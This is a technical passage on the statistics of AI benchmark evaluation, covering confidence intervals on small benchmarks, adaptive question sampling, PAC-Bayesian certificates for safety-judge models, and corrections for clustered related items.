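People often use benchmark scores to support claims about broad abilities or professional work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time while leaving out part of what it is meant to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate three inferences that such claims combine: from the observed error to the expected error on similar data, from that expected error to performance on other benchmarks, and from performance on those benchmarks to the task itself, such as classifying images in general. Sampling theory supports only the first. The second needs evidence from other datasets and metrics, and the third needs an argument that the items and the scoring rule represent the task.

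Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a word that applies to things examined before a certain future date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Both descriptions fit the observations, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Likewise, a model's correct answers to a set of legal questions are consistent with it being good at legal reasoning, good at legal questions that come with the relevant text, or good at recognising questions from familiar sources. More questions of the same kind may not distinguish between these descriptions, but a research request that requires finding current law would.

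Reynolds calls an inference from observed to unobserved cases projectible if the evidence justifies it for a stated target and use. The same score may strongly support a claim about further questions from a registered template but barely support one about open-ended professional work. Relevant evidence includes cases from the target itself, tests that vary features suspected of changing the result, background knowledge of which differences matter, and replication with new templates, sites or periods.

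Separate studies can each be sound and still fail to support a combined claim. In one of Reynolds's hypothetical cases, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. But the application also omits a controlling case on 20% of requests. The benchmark did not test search, and the lawyers were not looking for omissions, so a fifth of the final memos are defective. As a real precedent, Reynolds cites an evaluation of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues (2025). Vendors had advertised the tools as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases, but tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

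The law firm can avoid much of this chain by sampling its own requests and grading the final memos. Reynolds calls this replacement, because direct evidence takes the place of the inference from the benchmark. It is the main reply to the impossibility results, which concern inputs that the evaluator could not or did not sample. Suppose the firm has a log of 50,000 past requests, runs the system on 500 drawn at random and finds no defective memos. It can then conclude with 95% confidence that the defect rate over the whole log is at most 0.6%, without assuming anything about legal reasoning or how the requests arose. To extend this figure to next year's requests, which are outside the log, the firm still needs a linking assumption, such as that no change in the law will alter what its clients ask.

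## Experiments on coverage and tightness

The normal interval has only approximate coverage, and the limit theorem behind it does not show how far coverage falls short with 20 or 100 items. A simulation can measure the shortfall because the experimenter sets the true error rate and can count how often the interval contains it. If every item of a real benchmark has already been scored, repeatedly sampling from it can measure coverage of the pool error in the same way.

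### Small samples

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using normal intervals on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Such benchmarks are common where questions are expensive to write or run. The paper's examples include AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions.

The main simulation used 100 success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, it generated 200 artificial benchmarks of each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 benchmarks in total. The probability of a correct answer was the benchmark's success rate for every question, independent of the other answers. The simulation then computed several kinds of interval for each benchmark and counted how many contained the true rate.

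With 100 questions, the normal interval with a stated confidence of 95% contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage is much lower on smaller benchmarks, averaging about 77% with 10 questions and 50% with 3. These averages can be calculated exactly because the success rates are uniformly distributed, which makes every possible number of failures equally likely. Most of the shortfall comes from benchmarks on which the model gets everything right or everything wrong, since the interval then has zero width. That happens in 2 of 11 cases with 10 questions and in half the cases with 3.

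These averages over all success rates understate the problem for good models. If a model's true error rate is 1%, it has a 37% chance of answering all 100 questions correctly, and the normal interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times and uses the spread of their averages, also did badly in the simulations.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every error rate p that satisfies

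|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p̂ is the observed error rate. The normal interval uses p̂ instead of p under the square root, which is why it collapses when p̂ is zero. The other replacement is Bayesian. It starts from a uniform distribution over error rates, updates it to a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution after k failures in n questions, and reports the middle 95%. If a model passes all of 20 questions, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16.1% and the Bayesian one from 0.1% to 16.1%. The exact binomial interval runs from 0% to 16.8%.

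This simulation drew the success rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian interval uses as its prior, so the interval's average coverage is 95% by construction. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, its coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal interval, which is a much weaker result.

The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average but not at every error rate. With 100 questions and a true error rate of 0.17%, it covers the true rate only about 84% of the time, because a single failure puts the whole interval above that rate. Bowyer and colleagues prefer it to the exact interval, which they consider too wide. But the exact interval has at least 95% coverage at every error rate and is only 0.7 percentage points wider with 20 questions, so it is the better choice for a claim that must hold for one particular model.

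The same pattern appeared in more complicated settings. Normal intervals for the difference between two models were too narrow on small benchmarks, whether the models answered the same questions or different ones. For the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall and is not a simple average, bootstrap intervals were too narrow, while Bayesian intervals were close to their stated coverage. Fisher's exact test, the standard method for the odds ratio of two models, gave intervals that were too wide.

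All these simulations draw questions i.i.d. and measure coverage of the population error. But if an evaluator draws 100 questions at random from a large pool, her count of failures has almost the same distribution as in the simulation, so the normal interval for the pool error fails in the same way.

### Choosing questions adaptively from a fixed bank

Simple random sampling treats every question alike, although years of leaderboard results show which questions nearly all models pass and which ones models differ on. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, by Wu and colleagues, uses such results to choose which questions to score. Its method, Factorized Active Querying, estimates a model's accuracy (one minus the pool error) over the whole of a fixed question bank.

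The method describes each earlier model and each question by a short list of numbers, fitted so that combining a model's list with a question's list predicts whether the model passes the question. It gives a new model the average of the earlier models' lists, then updates that list after each answer. At every step, the method uses these lists to predict a failure probability p_j for each question j in the bank. It also assigns each question a probability q_j of being scored next.

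The estimate comes from a procedure that Wu and colleagues call Pro-Active Inference. Written for errors instead of accuracy, step t contributes

φ_t = (1/N) · Σ p_j + (1/N) · (y_i − p_i) / q_i

where i is the question drawn at that step and y_i is 1 if the model fails it and 0 if it passes. The estimate of pool error is the average of φ_t over all n steps.

The first term is the pool error implied by the predictions, and the second term corrects it. The difference y_i − p_i is the prediction's error on the question just scored, and dividing by q_i gives more weight to questions that were unlikely to be drawn. In the average over possible draws, each question's error is weighted by its probability q_j, which cancels the division by q_j, so the average correction is exactly (1/N) · Σ (y_j − p_j). Adding this to the first term gives the pool error, however bad the predictions are.

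Suppose a bank has 1,000 questions and the predictions imply a pool error of 8%. The method draws a question with a predicted failure probability of 30% and a selection probability of 1/500. If the model fails it, the correction is 0.7 × 500/1,000, or 35 percentage points, and φ_t is 43%. If the model passes, the correction is −15 points and φ_t is −7%. Individual values of φ_t vary widely, and only their average is a sensible estimate.

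All the randomness comes from the choice of questions, and the predictions affect only the interval's width. Suppose that a model would fail 300 of 1,000 questions, and that the predictions are exactly right for 700 of them. The model would fail half of the other 300, and each of these has a predicted failure probability of 50%. One uniformly drawn score has a variance of 0.21. Using the predictions lowers this to 0.075, and drawing only from the 300 uncertain questions lowers it to 0.0225. One question scored this way is then as informative as about nine drawn uniformly and scored without predictions.

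Real predictions are less accurate. Wu and colleagues collected results for about 4,400 models on 21,600 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They fitted the method to the older half of the models and tested it on the newer half. They ran 100 repetitions per model, with budgets of 2.5% to 25% of the questions. When the historical records were complete, the effective sample size was four to five times the number of questions scored. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,000 questions, scoring 1,500 questions gave an interval as narrow as scoring about 7,500 drawn uniformly.

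That comparison may be too favourable. The uniform baseline selects each question independently at random and divides the number of correct answers by the planned budget, not by the number of questions selected. If the reported widths follow that formula, a simple random sample would already have a variance 1.7 times smaller for a model with 40% accuracy. Wu and colleagues also reported the gain over the strongest baseline, which they picked after seeing the results to favour the baselines. That gain was 1.8 to 2.4 times, and is a safer guide to what an evaluator would save.

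The gain also depends on the historical results available. With only 0.1% of them, the method had a small advantage that disappeared at the two largest budgets. On a benchmark with no historical results, the method relied on the similarity of the questions to those of MMLU-Pro, and the effective sample size was at most 1.32 times the budget. Tuning the method requires additional queries on other models, which these figures don't include.

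Coverage was close to 95% throughout, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. It did not vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy. This is good evidence that coverage is close to 95% for typical models on these benchmarks, but the theorem behind the interval is asymptotic, so it does not guarantee 95% coverage at any particular budget.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple bound that holds at every sample size, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. With 1,200 queries its half-width was about 1.57, more than the whole range from 0 to 1. The reason is the division by q_i. To keep every question in play, the method makes 5% of its draws uniformly, so q_i can be as small as 0.05/N and a single correction can reach 20. The inequality must allow for this at every step, which gives

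20 × √( 2 · log(2/0.05) / 1,200 ) = 1.57

For a half-width of 5 points, the same formula requires about 1.2 million queries. Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 3.9 points with 1,200 uniform draws. Wu and colleagues suggest that bounds which adapt to the variance might be much tighter, but leave these to future work.

The small selection probabilities matter for safety tests too. Suppose a model fails 100 of 10,000 questions and the predictions rate all 100 as certain passes, so the method can select them only through the 5% of its draws that are uniform. With 1,000 questions scored, the method would miss every failure 61% of the time. A simple random sample of 1,000 would miss them all less than once in 10,000 times. Historical records help most when the new model fails where earlier models failed, which an evaluator looking for new kinds of failure should not assume.

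### Sampling without replacement

The original method can draw the same question twice, which wastes part of the budget. Removing scored questions from the bank prevents this, but Wu and colleagues warn that improvised versions can lose their coverage. For example, the correction may average over only the remaining questions while the first term still contains the old predictions for the scored ones, which leaves the errors in those predictions uncorrected.

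Suppose a bank of 1,000 questions has a pool error of 10% and every prediction is zero. An evaluator draws 500 questions uniformly without replacement but keeps the old formula. The formula multiplies her first draw by 1 and her last by about one half, because only 501 questions are left by then. The estimate averages 7.5% instead of 10%, with a half-width of about 2 points, so the interval usually misses the pool error.

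In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu and colleagues repair the formula by replacing the predictions for scored questions with their known outcomes:

φ_t = (1/N) · ( Σ scored y_j + Σ unscored p_j ) + (1/N) · (y_i − p_i) / q_i

Here q_i is the probability of drawing i from the questions that remain. The correction now covers exactly the questions whose outcomes are still predictions, and φ_t again equals the pool error on average. Even if the predictions are useless, this formula widens the interval only slightly. With uniform draws and constant predictions, the interval is less than 1% wider than the interval from a simple random sample when the evaluator scores a fifth of a large pool, and 8% wider when she scores half.

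The paper also corrects the variance estimate. The original version subtracts a squared term that contains the running estimate of the pool error, and random error in that estimate makes the square too large on average. This makes the estimated variance too small and the interval too narrow. The correction adds a term that is never negative and shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Wu and colleagues recommend it as the default.

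On eight datasets, the new method's coverage was near the stated level. In the vast majority of settings, it was more efficient than sequential active inference, an earlier method that goes through the items in a fixed order and decides for each whether to score it. But the simpler method of uniform sampling, with or without a correction based on predictions, was sometimes more efficient than the new method, because adaptive selection can add more variance than it removes when the predictions are poor. The evidence therefore supports using adaptive selection where good records exist, but not as a general replacement for random sampling.

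Both versions fix the number of queries in advance. *Cer-Eval* (2025) instead lets the evaluator set a target interval width. It divides the test items into groups, chooses adaptively which to score, and stops when the interval reaches that width. The paper reports that this takes 20% to 40% fewer test items at 95% confidence. The theorem for Pro-Active Inference does not cover stopping once the interval looks narrow enough, because it requires the number of queries to be chosen beforehand.

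### Certificates for safety judges

The experiments so far concern models that were fixed before the items were scored. PAC-Bayesian bounds also cover a model trained on the scored items, but for benchmarks of realistic size they are vacuous unless training changes the model very little. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) rely on this exception in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They adapt guardrail models, which decide whether a prompt or another model's response is safe, to new safety rules by training only a handful of parameters.

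In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to compute non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with more parameters than training examples. As Lamb and colleagues recount, Lotfi and colleagues later obtained tighter bounds by compressing the trained network, and in 2024 extended the method to language models. The language-model bounds apply to a model's own errors in predicting the next token of a text, which are less relevant to an evaluator than a judge's error rate.

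The prior is a code, like the one for prompt edits described earlier. Before seeing any labelled examples, the evaluator fixes the base model and a procedure that turns a file of bits into changes to its weights. Each bit adds log 2, or 0.69, to the divergence between posterior and prior. The billions of weights in the base model add nothing to it, because they are the same before and after training. A few more bits encode the length of the file, for example 11 for a file of 80 bits.

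With B bits in total and n training examples, the certificate is the largest error rate R that satisfies

kl(r‖R) ≤ ( B · log 2 + log( (2 + √(2n)) / α ) ) / n

where r is the error rate on the training examples and kl(r‖R) = r · log(r/R) + (1 − r) · log((1 − r)/(1 − R)). The bound covers every possible file at once, so the evaluator may train on the same examples in any way she likes.

The most common way to train few parameters is LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds a small trained correction to each. LoRA still takes 0.8 to 28 million bits, and all the resulting certificates were vacuous, even with 300,000 training examples. Lamb and colleagues therefore use a far smaller variant that trains one to four numbers per layer and rounds each to a few bits.

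Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so storing one 2-bit number per layer takes 64 bits. Each layer also needs a 16-bit scale to convert the rounded number back, which adds 512 bits for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues share one scale across all layers, which reduces the total to 80 bits. With 792 training examples and a training error of 15%, this lowers the certificate from about 65% to 34%.

For the version with the shared scale, the table gives the error rate on separate test examples, followed by the certified upper limit at 95% confidence. The headings give the numbers of training examples.

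| Judge | Egida (792) | OpenAI Moderation (1,344) | Aegis 2.0 (28,984) | BeaverTails (300,567) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.8% / 36.7% | 15.8% / 25.8% | 17.7% / 18.6% | 16.8% / 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 20.4% / 39.5% | 20.2% / 30.5% | 28.2% / 32.2% | 21.3% / 22.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 17.3% / 36.1% | 14.9% / 29.8% | 13.9% / 22.7% | 16.5% / 17.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.4% / 25.9% | 17.6% / 23.5% | 18.2% / 20.0% |
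| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15.8% / 36.0% | 14.3% / 26.5% | 15.1% / 17.8% | 16.2% / 16.9% |

Every limit is below 50%, and with 300,000 examples each is within 2 percentage points of the test error. With 792 examples, the gap is 19 to 24 points. The size of the base model makes little difference because the certificate penalizes only the changes to it. Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier score, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label, with similar results.

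Rounding shortens the file but introduces errors, so the shortest file does not always give the lowest certificate. On the two small benchmarks, 2 bits per number gave the lowest certificates on average. On the larger ones, 4 bits did, because the further reduction in file size per example was too small to make up for the additional mistakes.

The compact judges are also less accurate than the same models trained with ordinary LoRA. Their error rates are 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher on BeaverTails and 3 to 9 points higher on Egida. On Egida, the smallest Qwen3Guard model has a test error of 8.7% with LoRA and twice that in its compact version.

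An evaluator can bound that 8.7% without PAC-Bayesian theory, because the 196 test examples played no part in training. The same divergence formula gives an upper limit of about 16% for the LoRA judge, even after a union bound over the six LoRA configurations that Lamb and colleagues tried, while the certificate for the compact judge is 36.7%. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the LoRA limit uses 196 labelled examples that the certificate does not need, but it shows how much accuracy and tightness an evaluator gives up to get the certificate at this size.

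Lamb and colleagues compared the PAC-Bayesian certificate with a held-out bound more carefully, by setting aside part of the training data. When they held out very little, the PAC-Bayesian certificate was lower, by up to 27 points on Egida. The held-out bound became the lower of the two when they held out about 10% of the data on Egida and OpenAI Moderation (some 80 to 130 examples) and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two stayed within 3 points of each other.

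They object that held-out bounds use up scarce labels, and that these bounds do not explain why a model generalises, because a complex adaptation gets the same bound as a simple one with the same score. The second point is a fair reason for a theorist to prefer the certificate. It matters much less to someone deciding whether to deploy a judge, for whom a smaller upper bound on the same error rate is better.

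### Replacing the i.i.d. assumption with a random split

The certificates assume that the training examples are i.i.d. draws of prompts and responses from the distribution the judge will be used on, so the prompts, the model that answers them and its settings must stay the same. Lamb and colleagues state this and recommend computing a new certificate after any change. For a curated benchmark, however, the assumption is doubtful even if nothing changes.

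A random split can replace the i.i.d. assumption if the claim is about a fixed pool. The proof of the certificate uses the assumption only to show that e^(n · kl(r‖R)) is at most 2 + √(2n) on average for a judge fixed in advance. This expression is convex in the number of errors in the sample, so by Hoeffding's 1963 comparison its average under sampling without replacement is no larger than under independent draws from the same pool. The rest of the proof holds as in the transductive case, and the same number is a valid upper limit on pool error, whatever the pool contains.

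The condition on the prior is also easier to meet under the random-split reading. The base model may have trained on the entire pool, as long as its developers finished it before the split. Under the i.i.d. reading, the certificate would be invalid if the base model had already seen the training examples.

OpenAI Moderation has 1,680 prompts, of which Lamb and colleagues used 80% for training and 20% for testing. If they made that split with a random number generator, the 25.8% certificate for the smallest Qwen3Guard model is an upper limit on its error over all 1,680 prompts. This limit is of little use because four fifths of those prompts are the training examples. Suppose the model's training error was 13%. Even if it got every test prompt wrong, its error over all the prompts would be only 30.4%. For the 336 test prompts alone, the certificate implies a limit of 77%, which is 13% plus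 five times the 12.8-point gap between the training error and the certificate.

The random split is much more useful when the labelled examples are a small part of a large pool. A company with a log of 100,000 conversations could label a random 1,344 of them and train the judge on those. A certificate of 25.8% would then hold for the whole log, though not for later conversations. The limit for the unlabelled part of the log would be only 0.2 points higher.

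### Tightness at 200, 1,000 and 10,000 items

The next table compares 95% upper confidence limits on the error rate when the observed rate is 10% and the items are a random sample from a much larger pool. The first two rows are for a model fixed in advance. The next two are for a judge trained on labelled items. One of these holds out a fifth of the items for testing, and the other uses a certificate for an 80-bit adaptation. The last row applies the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to adaptively chosen questions.

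| Method | 200 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact interval | 14.2% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Hoeffding | 18.7% | 13.9% | 11.2% |
| Exact interval on a held-out fifth | 21.4% | 14.2% | 11.2% |
| PAC-Bayesian certificate, 80 bits | 48.6% | 24.7% | 14.0% |
| Adaptive questions, Azuma–Hoeffding | 100% | 100% | 59.0% |

At 200 items, only the exact interval for a fixed model is tight enough for most decisions. An evaluator who must also train on those items is better off holding some out, even though 40 test items leave a wide margin of error. The adaptive methods are hard to recommend at this size, because Wu and colleagues tested budgets of roughly 240 to 3,000 questions and found the lowest coverage with the smallest budgets.

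With 1,000 items, the exact limit is within 2 points of the observed rate. Adaptive selection is worth considering if the bank is much larger than the budget, good historical records exist and approximate coverage is acceptable. Doubling the effective sample size would lower the limit from 11.7% to about 11.1%, and a fivefold gain would lower it to about 10.7%. The certificate is still 15 points above the training error, which is tight enough to show that a judge beats a coin flip but not to choose between two good judges.

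At 10,000 items, the choice among methods for a fixed model hardly matters, since even Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit within 1.2 points of the observed error rate. The certificate's limit is within 4 points, and it can be used when every labelled example is needed for training. Holding out 2,000 items still gives a smaller upper limit than the certificate, unless training on only the other 8,000 raises the judge's error rate by nearly 3 points.

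## Studies of related items within benchmarks

Benchmarks often contain several items based on the same material. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, 9,622 questions refer to 588 passages. MGSM has 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python repositories, and GSM-Symbolic generates many problems from each of its templates. Questions by the same author may also resemble each other. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so a second question on that passage usually adds less information than a question on a new one. Whether an evaluator has to allow for this depends on how she chose the items and what she wants to estimate.

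### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between a model's scores on two items from the same family. It is also the share of the variance in scores that lies between families:

ρ = between-family variance / (between-family variance + within-family variance)

If ρ is 0, the model's results on items in the same family are no more alike than its results on any other items. If ρ is 1, the model passes or fails each family as a whole. With an error rate of 10% and ρ = 0.5, a model that has failed one item in a family has a 55% chance of failing another, since 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

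Suppose n items come in independently drawn families of m, and each score has variance σ². The variance of a family's total score is the sum of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Adding up the n/m families and dividing by n² gives

Var(mean score) = (σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. Even a weak correlation can substantially reduce the effective sample size when families are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for families of 10 and 3.4 for families of 25, where the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. The paper adds that the design effect corrects only a variance, so using the effective sample size in a binomial formula is a first approximation.

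### When related items matter

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 10 from each of 100 templates, with ρ = 0.5. An evaluator scores the model on all of them, and it fails 100. The pool error is exactly 10%, apart from run-to-run variation and grading mistakes, no matter how closely related the items are.

For a claim about new templates, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The standard error rises from 0.95 to 2.2 percentage points, and the 1,000 items give about as much information as 182 independent ones. The normal interval widens from 8.1%–11.9% to 5.6%–14.4%. For a claim about new items from the same 100 templates, the standard error is only 0.67 points, because the choice of templates adds no uncertainty. The ordinary standard error of 0.95 points is therefore wrong for all three targets. Even the 2.2-point figure is right only if the 100 templates are a random sample of templates.

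Suppose she scores only 200 of the 1,000 items, drawn one by one at random. The exact interval for 20 failures is still 6.6% to 14.5%. Some of the 200 will share a template, but the interval needs no adjustment for this, for the same reason that the 60 rewordings in the earlier example needed none.

If she instead draws 20 templates at random and scores all ten items from each, she needs the design effect even for pool error, and the standard error rises from 1.9 to 4.4 points. In the extreme case, the model fails every item from 10 templates and none from the other 90, and she has a 9.5% chance of drawing 20 templates with no failures. If that happened and she treated the 200 passes as a simple random sample, she would report a pool error of at most 1.3% when it is actually 10%. If she drew 200 items individually, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in a billion.

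For a draw in two stages, survey textbooks give the variance

(1 − t/T) · B/t + (1 − v/m) · W/(tv)

where the evaluator draws t of T families and v of the m items in each, B is the variance of the families' error rates, and W is the average variance within a family. The first term disappears when she samples every family, and the second when she scores every item in the families she sampled. For a claim about new families, T is in effect infinite, so the first term remains even if she has scored the whole benchmark.

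In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) give the rule for economics, where researchers routinely adjust standard errors for groups such as states. They argue that correlation within groups is not enough to require this adjustment. An analyst who draws individual units at random from the population of interest can estimate the population average without it. They also warn that an unnecessary adjustment can make intervals far too wide. In the example with 200 individually drawn items, the adjusted standard error would be about 2.9 points instead of 1.9.

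A 2017 version of the paper (Abadie, Athey and colleagues) illustrates this with a simulated population of 10 million units in 100 groups. A treatment has an effect of +1 in half the groups and −1 in the other half. The simulation drew about 1% of the units at random and estimated the average effect, and repeated this 10,000 times. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average 95.0% of the time. Clustered intervals contained it 100% of the time, and their standard errors were about seven times larger. The clustered intervals would have been right if the 100 groups had been drawn at random from a larger set. The analyst cannot tell from the sample whether other groups exist, so she has to know how the units were chosen and which groups her claim covers.

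The usual adjustment is also too large when the sample includes most of the groups of interest. In US census data that covered every state, the adjustment made the standard error for the effect of college on earnings about 23 times larger. A corrected formula by Abadie and colleagues made the standard error only about three times larger.

### Clustered standard errors on real benchmarks

Families usually differ in size. Miller therefore recommends a clustered standard error, which needs neither equal families nor a separate estimate of ρ:

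SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different items in the same family. If a model scores below average on two questions about the same passage, the product of the two deviations from s̄ is positive and adds to the variance.

Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM. On RACE-H, a set of 3,498 reading questions on 1,045 passages, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, advises clustering on the unit of randomization. This agrees with the rule from economics that an evaluator should cluster by passage if she randomly selects passages, but shouldn't cluster if she randomly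 selects single questions from a fixed pool. When every question in a benchmark is scored, as in these cases, the larger standard errors measure only the uncertainty about performance on new passages or problems.

Of these studies, *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) has the strongest correlation between related items. It is an industrial maintenance benchmark that generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, ρ ranged from 0.872 to 0.914. The design effect is about 40, so the effective sample size is only 127 to 133. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation increases the half-width of a 95% interval from 1.2 to 7.5 points. At the other extreme, *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals in 1,200 pairs, six for each of 200 sets of literature. Resampling whole sets instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, and the ranking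 of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

The table puts these results on a common scale. Except for *DiagnosticIQ*, each design effect is the square of the reported ratio, and ρ is calculated from the design effect and the average family size. The values of ρ are rough where families differ in size.

| Benchmark | Family | Items per family | Design effect | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | passage | 16 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
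| RACE-H | passage | 3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| MGSM | problem in ten languages | 10 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | rule | 45 | 40 | 0.9 |
| *What Proves You Wrong* | set of literature | 6 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0.05 to 0.12 |

*DiagnosticIQ* concludes that three leading models whose scores are within one point of each other are not statistically separable. Intervals for single models are imperfect evidence for this, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Miller gives a clustered formula for the difference between two models that accounts for this. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models on popular benchmarks. If two models' scores also had a correlation of 0.7 across rules, the half-width of the interval for their difference would be about 5.8 points, so a one-point lead would still be weak evidence of which model would do better on new rules.

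### Families without labels

Many benchmarks don't record which items belong together. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden relations between prompts in the results of 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks. They compared the pattern of passes and failures across models for every pair of prompts. They also shuffled each model's results across prompts, which kept its average score but broke any connection between prompts. The real patterns were more alike than the shuffled ones on all four benchmarks, though not by every measure they tried.

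This was an early demonstration that prompts are not interchangeable, but it does not show that they fall into groups of related prompts. The shuffling also removes any tendency for the same prompts to be hard for different models. Independently drawn prompts of varying difficulty would therefore give the same result.

Ailem and colleagues also tested how much the rankings depend on weighting every prompt equally. When they grouped prompts with similar results and reweighted them accordingly, some models moved by as many as five places. They also tried 100,000 sets of random weights. Scores varied by up to 10 points on three of the benchmarks, and on ANLI, a 1,200-prompt test of logical inference, the top two models changed places about half the time. But scores would vary by roughly this much even if the prompts were unrelated. With 1,200 prompts and an accuracy of 80%, a randomly weighted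 score has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the highest and lowest of 100,000 such scores are about 10 points apart.

They also looked for causes, and found that prompts with similar wording had similar results only on CNN/Daily Mail, a summarisation benchmark. On ANLI, wording did not predict which prompts had similar results, but annotators' explanations of why a model had failed did. In several cases the explanation was that the model could not do arithmetic. Two items can therefore belong to the same family for a model even if they share no words or subject.

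Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, rely on similarity of meaning instead. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and use the Hopkins statistic to measure how tightly the embeddings cluster. This statistic compares distances between neighbouring prompts with distances from random points to the nearest prompt. A value of 0.5 indicates no clustering, and values near 1 indicate strong clustering. All 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks scored between 0.61 and 0.90. These scores are weak evidence of dependence, because ordinary text would rarely be spread as evenly as the random points, and similar prompts need not have similar results.

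They then fitted a hierarchical model that groups the prompts by embedding, treats the number of groups as unknown, and gives all prompts in a group the same success probability. They tested it on four small sets of attack prompts, of 36 to 64 prompts each, and two 2.8-billion-parameter language models. Its errors in predicting held-out results were 4% to 73% lower than those of models that ignored the groups. Using the model, they estimated that the number of prompts overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

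The hierarchical model's overall score gives every group equal weight, so it does not estimate pool error. If a pool had 60 rewordings of one question that the tested model always fails and 40 unrelated questions that it always passes, the pool error would be 60%, but the average over the 41 groups would be 2.4%. Either figure may be useful, but an evaluator has to choose between them. In one of the paper's tests, the plain attack success rate was 31%, while the hierarchical model gave 25% or 26%, depending on the embedding, and groups labelled by people gave 20%.

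Its hierarchical intervals also cover less uncertainty than the word "correcting" suggests. They mainly cover uncertainty about success rates within the groups already in the set, and don't allow for the possibility that a new set of prompts would contain other groups. Such an allowance should make an interval wider, but in the same test the plain interval ran from 22% to 40%, while the hierarchical ones ran from 24% to 28% and from 25% to 26%. The hierarchical intervals are narrow because 25 runs per prompt measure the success rates within existing groups well.

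### Drawing a sample from few sources

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how coverage changes when an evaluator samples from fewer families. The first experiment used 250 GSM-Symbolic templates, with 20 problems from each. A small mathematics model answered every problem 64 times. Qiu then repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100, 50, 20 or 10 templates, used 16 of the 64 answers to each problem, and checked whether a 95% interval contained the score for the whole pool.

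| Templates × problems | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout because its formula does not depend on which problems share a template. Resampling whole templates helped, but ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates vary.

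Qiu proposes estimating ρ from a pilot study on other families and using it to widen the ordinary interval. A pilot with templates from 15 of the original questions gave ρ = 0.74. With ten problems per template, the widened interval is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8, times as wide as the ordinary one. On templates from the other 85 questions, the ordinary interval's coverage of the pool score fell from 99% to 54% as the sample was concentrated in fewer templates. The widened intervals covered the pool score 93% to 98% of the time.

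The second experiment used public results from 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks from the same repository are only weakly related, with a median ρ of 0.034. When Qiu drew 40 of the 500 tasks individually at random, the ordinary interval had 95% coverage, as the rule for individually drawn items predicts, even though the tasks share 12 repositories. When all 40 tasks came from a single repository, coverage fell to 83%. Resampling whole repositories gave much lower coverage, 53% for two repositories and 0% for one, since a single repository leaves nothing to resample. Widening the interval using a ρ estimated from ten other systems raised coverage to 94% or 95%, and results from three systems worked nearly as well.

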